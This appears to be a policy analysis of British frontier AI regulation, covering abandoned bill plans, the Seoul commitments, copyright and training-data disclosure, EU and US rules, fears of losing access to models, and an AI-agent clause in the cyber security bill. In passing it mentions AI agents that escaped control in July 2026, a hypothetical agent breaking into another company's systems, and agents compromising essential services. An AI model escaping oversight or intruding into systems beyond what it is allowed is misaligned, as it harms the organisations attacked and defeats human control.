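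Any new duties would have applied to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Ministers proposed identifying them with "dynamic thresholds" that combined the computing power used to train a model with its scores on tests of risky abilities. Each measure partly makes up for the other's weakness. A company can calculate computing power before training starts, so it would know early whether the law applied, but better methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing power. Tests measure the danger more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists. Keeping the thresholds up to date would probably have required secondary legislation.

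The possible duties were broader than those in Labour's later plan. Conservative ministers mentioned transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias. They promised an update by the end of 2024 but lost the election in July.

### Labour's short bill

The statutory code that Kyle proposed in opposition would have required companies to share test results. According to Deniston and colleagues, they would also have had to carry out safety tests and tell the government if they planned to develop a system above a certain level of capability. Advance notice would have helped AISI because its slower tests take weeks, and today it may learn about a model only when the developer decides to mention it.

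Kyle also said that Labour would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. "Release" could mean publishing the data or only giving it to officials. Publication would let independent researchers check a company's claims, but some results could help an attacker.

In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, described a bill with two parts. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements with leading developers binding, according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Tech Monitor reported the same two parts. Computing adds that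 Kyle promised technology companies the bill would deal only with the most advanced models and would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which MPs and peers attach any measure they like.

Officials seem to have started writing the bill. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, described the government as drafting one. It took the bill's two aims from media reports, so it does not independently confirm them. It also warned that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how to test for them.

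Kyle planned to make voluntary agreements binding but did not specify which ones. He talked about testing, which suggests he meant the promise that developers made at Bletchley in 2023. The Tony Blair Institute wrote of "AI safety commitments", which sounds more like the longer list that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. A law based on the Bletchley promise would have let AISI examine models, while one based on the Seoul list would also have covered how companies assess risks, when they stop work on a model and what they tell the public.

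The Guardian reported that the short bill would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test. This needed a separate legal power because independence would not have given AISI a right to see any model. The Guardian linked the requirement to fears that AI could become advanced enough to threaten humanity.

"Hand over" is vague too. It could mean providing the model's weights or just an account on the company's servers. If the law had required only "access", a company could have complied by offering AISI the version it sells to customers instead of the "helpful-only" version that AISI asks for.

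### The comprehensive bill of 2025

When Kyle dropped the short bill and promised a "comprehensive" one instead, he added copyright to its scope. Nobody in government appears to have said whether the duties on testing would stay the same. A government source told the Guardian only that officials had been meeting "both creators and tech people" and had heard interesting ideas.

The government was still far from a final text. In a July 2025 Lords exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister promised a consultation on the wider bill and said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". No consultation appears to have followed.

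The evidence for each proposed duty varies a good deal:

| Proposed duty or change | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Make voluntary testing agreements binding | Kyle's public remarks as a minister | Strong |
| Make AISI an arm's-length body | Kyle's public remarks as a minister | Strong |
| Give AISI models to test | A newspaper report | Fairly strong, because it fits Kyle's remarks |
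| Share test results; give notice of powerful new systems | Kyle's remarks in opposition | Moderate; he may have dropped the notice |
| Follow new copyright rules | Kyle's statement to the Commons | Strong on the subject, weak on the details |
| Disclose training data and web crawlers | An official consultation on copyright | Moderate; ministers never tied it to the bill's text |
| Publish risk frameworks and thresholds | The Seoul commitments | Weak; an inference from "voluntary agreements" |
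| Report incidents | None | No sign that ministers planned it |

### Safety information and the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are the best guide to what a transparency requirement on safety might have contained. Sixteen companies signed them at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks, by the Paris summit of February 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises. A company agrees to:

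1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider outside tests as well as its own.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to crossing them.
3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from thieves.
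4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk down far enough, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep improving its assessments, thresholds and safeguards.
6. Give its staff clear responsibilities and enough resources to keep these promises.
7. Tell the public how it is doing all this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It should still share details it can't publish with trusted bodies, including its home government, "as appropriate".
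8. Explain what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing its models and checking that it follows its framework.

The companies also endorsed some existing good practice, such as publicly reporting what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses are inappropriate.

A duty to publish a framework would have been easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether a company has published one, but judging whether the framework is any good is much harder. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the thresholds and safeguards "absolutely crucial" but hard to evaluate or turn into commitments. It warned that a company could publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing.

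Making companies obey their own frameworks would also have encouraged them to promise less, because a company with strict thresholds would have been more likely to break the law than one with lax thresholds. Parliament could have avoided this by setting minimum standards, but ministers would then have had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it found in November 2026.

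The commitments require companies to publish an account of a model's abilities and limits, but not the test results behind it. Kyle wanted companies to share those results with the government.

In the Seoul commitments, companies agree to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses and to "work toward information sharing", but they do not promise to report incidents to anyone. A bill that only made the Seoul text binding would not have required OpenAI to tell British officials about the agents that escaped in July 2026.

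The text would also have needed changes to be much use to Britain. It defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that is the US government, so they could keep their promise to share confidential information by sharing it only there. A British law would have had to name AISI or another British body instead.

The bill would also have had to replace the phrase "as appropriate", which lets a company decide whether to assess a model during training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers the promises on early risk assessment and information sharing together. A company might give officials its training plans, early test results or only a warning that a model has crossed a threshold. One regret expressed in the commentary on the Effective Altruism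 Forum was that the text did not cover companies' internal use of new models, where some of the risk may arise.

The promises were misunderstood even in Parliament. In the Lords exchange of July 2025, Viscount Colville said that companies at Bletchley had agreed not to release frontier models without a "safety card" explaining how they had tested them. The Seoul text contains no such ban. Under it, companies are expected to report a model's capabilities publicly, but there is no deadline, so a company could publish its report weeks after launch without clearly breaking its promise.

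### Training data and the copyright dispute

Authors and artists usually can't tell whether an AI developer has used their work. In a statement on the government's copyright consultation, Chris Bryant, the creative industries minister, acknowledged that rights holders were struggling to control how developers used their work (Hansard, *Tuesday 17th December 2024*, 2024). He said developers were also finding the law difficult to navigate, which was affecting investment.

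The consultation offered four options. Ministers could leave copyright law unchanged, require a licence for all training on copyrighted work, allow such training freely, or allow it unless the owner opted out. They preferred the opt-out, with transparency measures. The law firm TLT explains that these could have required companies to keep records, disclose the works and datasets they used, and give details of their web crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Without such disclosure, a novelist who opts out has no way of checking whether companies used her books.

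Ministers had not decided how much companies should disclose. The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* asked how detailed the disclosures should be, what they would cost and how to make companies comply.

Most of the 11,520 responses rejected the government's plan. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that 81% of respondents preferred licences in all cases, and more than 90% thought developers should disclose their sources. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and creative industries, and many used template letters, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

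The argument about transparency was mostly about how much detail developers should disclose. Many creative businesses wanted enough information to identify individual works, and the News Media Association asked for file names and digital identifiers. Developers replied that one web page may contain several works with different owners, that no complete register of works exists, and that they don't train on everything they collect. Technology companies also worried about trade secrets. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets and models, said good documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools.

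Some respondents suggested a compromise in which companies would publish a list of their datasets, and a rights holder who suspected a breach could ask about particular works, much as people can already ask a company what personal data it holds about them. This looks like the most workable version because developers would not have to publish billions of entries, although they would still have to keep records good enough to answer the requests.

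Before ministers had responded to the consultation, the House of Lords tried to require disclosure through the data bill. When ministers refused, Beeban Kidron, the film director and peer who campaigned for the change, told the Guardian that they "have shafted the creative industries".

The peers failed to get disclosure rules into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but they did secure a requirement for ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted work in AI development. The report had to cover transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement, as well as the effect of copyright on developers' access to data.

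When the report appeared on 18 March 2026, ministers dropped their preference for an opt-out. They agreed that transparency would help rights holders, but proposed only to develop best practice with industry and to watch how foreign disclosure rules worked. This work would inform "any future potential legislation". British law still did not require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they had used. Copyright had been the main reason for planning a larger bill, and ministers had now decided they weren't ready to legislate on it. The King's Speech eight weeks later did not include an AI bill.

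The report also shows that ministers feared losing access to foreign models well before the White House interrupted AISI's testing that September. Some rights holders wanted British copyright rules to apply to any model sold in Britain, wherever the developer had trained it. Ministers declined, partly because some companies might withdraw their models, delay them or remove features. Ministers had limited evidence of how companies would respond and described the effects as uncertain.

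Disclosure would also have been less useful to British creators than the campaign implied. In the Getty Images case, the court accepted that bringing an infringing model into Britain could break copyright law, but ruled that Stability AI's model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. Getty's appeal was still pending in March 2026. If the judgment stands, a novelist who learns that an American company trained a model on her books abroad may have no claim in Britain. She could still use the information to negotiate a licence or sue in the United States.

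### An American model comes to Britain

Suppose an American company that signed the Seoul commitments starts training a model in January and releases it in Britain in September. In November it discovers that an agent using the model has broken into another company's computers. The table compares what the company would have to disclose. The columns for 2024 and 2025 are reconstructions.

| Stage | Voluntary commitments | 2024 plan | 2025 plan |
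|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, January | No notice to Britain | Notice to the UK government, if Kyle kept that duty | Probably as in 2024 |
| Before release, summer | Model to AISI if the company agrees; confidential safety details to the US government, as appropriate | Model to AISI by law; test results to the UK government | Probably as in 2024 |
| Release, September | Safety framework already public; public account of the model's abilities and limits | The same, possibly as a legal duty | The same, plus a public summary of training data and crawlers |
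| Incident, November | No duty to tell Britain | Unknown | Unknown |
| A novelist asks about her books | No duty to answer | No duty to answer | Possibly a duty to answer |

The 2024 plan would have made the most difference in the summer. AISI could have insisted on seeing the model, and would have had eight months' notice if Kyle had kept the duty to report plans for powerful systems. In that time, it could have prepared tests for the abilities the company expected and arranged trials with human volunteers. Under the voluntary commitments, the company could offer AISI the model a week before launch or choose not to offer it.

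The 2025 plan would mainly have helped the novelist. AISI could learn little from a list of datasets about whether the model could attack a computer network, although details of any biological data might help it judge other risks. As far as anyone outside government knows, neither plan would have required the company to report the break-in. If the victim had noticed it, they might have told British officials.

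### What ministers never settled

By December 2026 the government was hoping to deal with some of these matters through an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that ministers want a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, but has not ruled out introducing protections at home before the talks finish. Negotiators will face several questions that the bill left unanswered.

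Labour never defined which companies the bill would cover. Its manifesto referred to a "handful", but sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, including IBM and Samsung, which few people would count among the leading frontier developers. DeepSeek was not one of the sixteen, although AISI found its open models only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. A law limited to the most advanced models might have left out open models like DeepSeek's.

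Most frontier developers are also based abroad. In 2024 the Conservatives were still considering how far any duties should reach beyond Britain. A law could have applied to any company offering a model to British users, as the Online Safety Act does for social networks. Constantin reports that Reynolds called an AI law "not something any one country could pass".

Labour did not give a threshold either. Kyle's "certain level of capability" could have meant a score on a dangerous task, an amount of computing power or a minister's decision. A vague threshold would have been hardest for companies just below the frontier, which might not have known whether they had to notify the government before training.

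No minister appears to have proposed a penalty. The Conservatives had asked whether civil or criminal liability needed updating, but gave no answer. A fine based on worldwide turnover, like Ofcom's, would have been an obvious choice, because a fixed sum large enough to ruin a small developer might mean little to Google. It is also unclear who would have imposed the penalty. If AISI had become the regulator, companies might have told its engineers less, but a separate regulator would have had to hire its own technical staff or rely on AISI's.

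The most important question was whether the government could block a release. The Conservatives had asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development or control its open release. Kyle's two-part plan covered neither, and the Guardian reported a duty to submit models for testing but not what would happen if one failed. Making the fourth Seoul promise binding would have helped a little, by making it illegal for a company to release a model it had judged too dangerous. But that decision would still have been the company's, even if AISI disagreed.

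Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), raised the subject again on 5 December 2026. She called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open ones, before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Regulators in those industries can refuse to approve a product, whereas Metreweli's proposal, as Business Quarter describes it, would give researchers access to models but no power to stop their release.

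## How closely must UK rules match those of the US and the EU?

Parliament is legally free to pass any AI law it likes, because Britain has left the EU and no treaty with the United States governs its AI rules, but it faces practical limits. The EU's AI Act already binds British companies that sell AI into the EU, so very different rules at home would make those companies do some of the same work twice. Most of the companies that make frontier models are based in the United States, whose government has shown that it can stop them supplying foreigners.

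The EU prefers binding duties, while the White House has mostly favoured voluntary commitments. But three American states have passed laws on frontier models that overlap considerably with the EU's, so British ministers have more room to legislate than they tend to admit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when people in the EU use only a system's output. For example, a recruitment firm in Leeds that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Germany must follow the Act for that work, even though the UK has no equivalent law.

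The Act treats recruitment and credit scoring as "high-risk" uses, with duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in the spring EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. eTrade for all describes the 16-month delay as a sign of a gap between the EU's ambition and its capacity to regulate. The delay gives some support to British ministers' decision in 2023 to leave such uses to existing regulators. In the same package, EU lawmakers banned AI tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images, and gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply.

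They did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A company that offers such a model in the EU must:

- keep technical documentation and show it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

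Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities justify it.

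*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggested that the British frontier AI bill, which it expected within weeks, might use a similar trigger. It also warned that computing thresholds were becoming less effective because developers relied less on one huge initial training run to improve their models. Britain may have gained a little by waiting, since it can now see how the EU's threshold works before choosing its own.

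The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote. The code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Slaughter and May's *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI code delayed until August* records that the experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025. The code appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

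Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. AISI has none of these powers. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

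Few British companies have to follow the EU's rules for systemic risk, because few train models large enough to be covered. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The rules matter to Britain mostly because American developers now prepare documents for the EU that a British law could also require.

### Northern Ireland

Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland still follows some EU laws, mainly on goods, so that trucks can cross the Irish border without checks. The Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement on trade after Brexit, lists these laws. The AI Act is newer than most of them and would be added only if the UK and the EU agreed. A British minister normally can't agree unless the Northern Ireland Assembly votes in favour, with support from both unionists and nationalists. If the UK and the EU fail to agree on adding a law within the framework's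 scope, the EU can respond with proportionate measures.

They do not appear to have added the AI Act so far. A chatbot company in Belfast that sells only within the UK is therefore in the same position as one in Bristol. But a Belfast manufacturer whose machine contains AI must follow the Act when it sells the machine in Dublin. The Act also amends some EU vehicle laws that already apply in Northern Ireland, so later vehicle rules could bring parts of it to Belfast even if the Act itself is not added.

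A law limited to frontier models would cause little trouble at the Irish border, since it would cover a handful of foreign developers and no physical goods. Trouble would be more likely if Britain wrote its own rules for AI in machinery or medical devices, because manufacturers in Northern Ireland might have to meet two sets of rules.

### American rules

The United States has no federal AI law. According to eTrade for all, more than 28 states had passed some kind of AI law by the end of 2025. California's SB 53 is the most important for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

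California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its risks. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, which the Seoul commitments don't require.

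Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that California's law trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold most of the expertise. It also makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. That evidence should then help lawmakers decide what else they need. California passed the law partly to obtain such evidence, which British ministers have said since 2023 that they want before they legislate.

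New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

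In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His own approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If the audits go ahead, Britain could ask to see the results without requiring any new work. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and the accord has no more legal force than the British arrangement.

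### The Paris summit and the technology deal

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 was an early indication of which side it might favour if it had to choose between the US and the EU. The EU and about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed the declaration. It called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, but it had no legal force, so signing would not have required Britain to change any rules. Downing Street denied that it was following the US, and Britain did sign other agreements at the summit on cyber security and sustainability. The government's stated reasons were plausible and differed from US Vice-President JD Vance's complaint about excessive regulation.

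Seven months later, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as an informal memorandum on nuclear energy, quantum technology and AI, with plans to align policy and develop AI standards together. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure.

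The deal soon ran into trouble over trade. The Americans objected to British limits on their farm products, to the Online Safety Act and to the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks resumed in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but tax and online safety remained unresolved. Companies have abandoned some of the promised investment. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

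The dispute is a better guide to American pressure than the Paris summit because money was at stake. Since February 2025 the Trump administration has said it will use tariffs to respond to foreign taxes and regulations that it considers discriminatory. A British law on the most capable models would fall mainly on American companies because they make most of those models. Washington might call that discrimination even if the law treated Chinese and British developers the same way.

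So far, though, Britain has kept both the tax and the Online Safety Act. Starmer's government almost cut the tax in return for lower tariffs, and Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss the tax. American pressure has given Britain more to lose by regulating, but Britain has sometimes regulated anyway.

### Could one set of documents satisfy everyone?

The table compares the two binding systems with Britain's voluntary one. The EU's deadlines and outside tests come from its code of practice.

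| | California | EU | UK voluntary arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; strictest duties usually above 10²⁵ operations | Companies that choose to take part |
| Published framework | Required, with yearly review | Framework goes to the Commission; public summary where needed | Promised at Seoul |
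| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| Outside testing | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions | AISI, if the developer agrees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

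EU and California rules differ most in their penalties and much less in the paperwork they require. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in the EU, while it would take hundreds of separate violations in California to reach a similar sum.

A developer could start with the EU's list of risks, which is longer than California's. The EU code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. California's law covers versions of the first three. A framework that covers all four, explains the developer's thresholds and names the people responsible would meet most of the terms of the EU code, California's law and the Seoul commitments. The developer would publish it with sensitive details removed, as California allows, and send the full version to the Commission.

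The same approach works at release. With some additions, the system cards that companies already publish could serve both as the report California requires on a new model and as the public account of a model's abilities that companies promised at Seoul. A longer, confidential version could go to Brussels. For incidents, a company would need one procedure that meets the shortest deadline. If it had told California within 24 hours that people were in danger, it could send much the same report to London with almost no extra work.

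British authors would also get some benefit from the EU's disclosure rules, because companies must publish a summary of their training content that anyone can read. The summary covers large datasets and the main websites a company copied from, so it will rarely show whether the company used a particular book.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends that Britain align its rules with the Seoul commitments and with the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. Its reason is market size. Companies often adopt EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more (the "Brussels effect"). A "London effect" is less likely, and companies might leave Britain rather than follow unfamiliar rules. Parliament could reduce that risk by letting companies meet British duties with documents written for the EU or California. California's law has a similar provision for incident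 reports, allowing the state to accept compliance with a suitable federal rule.

Early access for AISI does not fit this scheme, because documents prepared for California or Brussels would not give its staff a helpful-only model several weeks before launch. The Commission's power to examine models is meant for checking compliance, not for routine testing before release. A British law that required only documents would therefore add little to what companies already do, while one that made testing compulsory would add a significant requirement.

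### Would a British law cost access?

Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He worried that Britain might take a legal step and lose "access to the frontier models" as a result. Constantin reports that Reynolds also attributed AI's development largely to competition between the United States and China, and thought that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. According to Business Quarter, he argued that Britain might then lack the technology it needed to defend itself against AI's risks.

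Other members of the government have been more open to a law. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Kanishka Narayan told Reuters earlier in the year that ministers would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it seemed likely to help. A week before the interview, Burnham told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and let independent experts check their work, perhaps from inside their laboratories (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham presented these as principles for an international agreement, so Reynolds did not contradict him outright, but the government was asking other countries to accept duties that it thought too risky to impose alone.

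Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had written in November that most of the leading models come from companies beyond the UK's jurisdiction. These statements are compatible because Britain can't tell OpenAI how to train a model in California but can set conditions for selling that model to a British hospital, much as it does with American medicines.

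Byrne's point is strongest for models on general sale, where a company that refuses the conditions loses its British customers. It is weaker for dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, because a developer can use a model internally for months without selling it. It is also weak for open models, which people in Britain can download from abroad. A company could also decide to give up its British customers rather than meet the conditions. That seems unlikely if the conditions resemble those in California and the EU, and more likely if they include long tests that delay a launch.

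A US licensing requirement, rather than any British law, led to the serious loss of access to AI models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

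Britain's good relations with Anthropic did not help. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations to have Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer pointed out that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice. A parliamentary committee later warned that foreign powers could remove British access to important technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). In September AISI lost early access to several new models for some weeks.

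These episodes show that avoiding regulation does not guarantee access, but they don't show that regulation is safe. An American administration willing to cut off an ally over security worries might do so more readily if that ally had also annoyed it with a new law. Reynolds's fear is therefore reasonable, but he has not said how much more likely a law would make a cutoff, and the worst interruption so far happened without such a law.

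The Guardian reported on the day of the interview that officials had a narrower fear, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. This is more plausible than a general withdrawal from the British market, because developers give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily and would lose no sales by stopping. But the damage would depend on the law's design. A duty to publish a framework and report incidents need not involve AISI, whose staff could keep testing models by agreement while another body enforced the duty.

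Companies' attitudes are also more mixed than Reynolds's warning implies. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some in that world that "intervention is needed". Companies may be more willing to say this about a global agreement than about British fines. Still, a developer that wants governments to act would find it awkward to leave Britain over a request for documents it already sends to the EU.

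Ministers have ways to reduce the dependence that worries Reynolds, though none is quick. In January 2026 they told peers that they were aiming for resilience, not total self-reliance (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). By June they were describing £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for them. They suggest negotiating guaranteed access, keeping open models as a fallback, and sharing computing power with nearby countries. If Washington were willing to give a written guarantee, that would answer Reynolds's objection better than continued restraint.

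### What delayed 7% of releases?

The best figures on regulation and access come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 language model releases by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked when each reached the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge why some arrived late or not at all. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

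Opponents of new rules have cited the British figure. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it is evidence that "regulatory friction" is already delaying British access, and uses it to criticise a government plan for new powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But Britain has no AI law, so the friction must have had another cause.

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Overall, the main cause appears to have been data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than those that handle only text.

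GovAI's summary does not divide the causes by country, but its totals give a rough minimum for Britain. There were about 26 British cases (7 per cent of 375 releases), and only 12 of the 68 cases overall were not attributed to regulation. Even if all 12 were British, regulation would still be the main cause of about half of the British cases, and the true share is probably higher. Some of the British cases attributed to regulation may have started with EU rules, if a company treated Europe as a single market and held back in Britain too.

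Meta had the study's highest rates of models arriving late or not at all, at about 26% in the EU and about 15% in the UK. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train AI on British users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. It went ahead that autumn, under broadly the same law, after changing the plan to make it easier for people to object.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. This explanation should interest British ministers more than the 7% figure, because it suggests that uncertainty about a rule can delay a product as much as the rule itself. A short law with clear duties might therefore cause fewer delays than spending years promising a law without writing it.

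The delays were also less serious than they look from the percentages. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, although software developers there could use it from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in either market. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

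John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, was more cautious, telling Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. This is sensible, since even a short wait for a new model may matter if it is good at finding security flaws and attackers already have it.

The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, which is encouraging for anyone who wants Britain to adopt similar duties. But it covered only the ten months of the Act's rules on general-purpose models before the Commission could impose fines. It also provides little evidence about the compulsory testing that Reynolds rejected, because no market in the study required it. And because GovAI measured delays relative to the United States, its method would record no delay if a British test made a company postpone a launch everywhere.

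## What does the AI agent clause in the cyber security bill do?

While ministers were putting off a frontier AI bill, they added a clause on AI agents to the cyber security bill. The clause would let them make rules for cases where someone may have lost control of an AI agent and it may have compromised the computer systems of an essential service, such as a hospital. Nobody would have new duties until ministers write those rules, consult on them and win votes in Parliament.

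### How AI agents got into the bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations from 2018, which are Britain's only cross-sector cyber security rules, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*. The 2018 rules require operators of essential services, including energy, transport, health care and drinking water, to protect their systems and report serious incidents. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies. The bill adds large data centres and companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances. According to a minister in a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, it also adds medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT and often have deep access to their systems. Regulators could bring in other companies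 one at a time by designating them as "critical suppliers".

The government introduced the bill in November 2025 without a clause on AI. In February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed an amendment on how essential services decide whether an incident is serious enough to report (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). He wanted them to consider whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way that nobody in the sector had seen before, even if staff had prevented the damage. MPs did not add this to the bill.

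*UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that members complained of the bill having an "AI-shaped hole in it" during the Lords' first full debate on 14 July. Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones then proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Lord Tarassenko wanted digital services that rely on AI to follow guidance from AISI. Another UK Parliament list of amendments includes Lord Clement-Jones's proposed clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI, which would have made it something close to a regulator.

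On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that he was considering how to strengthen the bill against loss of control, and a week later the government tabled its own clause, with a different design. The Lords agreed to it at report stage on 26 October and finished with the bill on 2 November. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament. It is unclear whether MPs accepted every change or whether the bill has since become law.

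### What the clause lets ministers do

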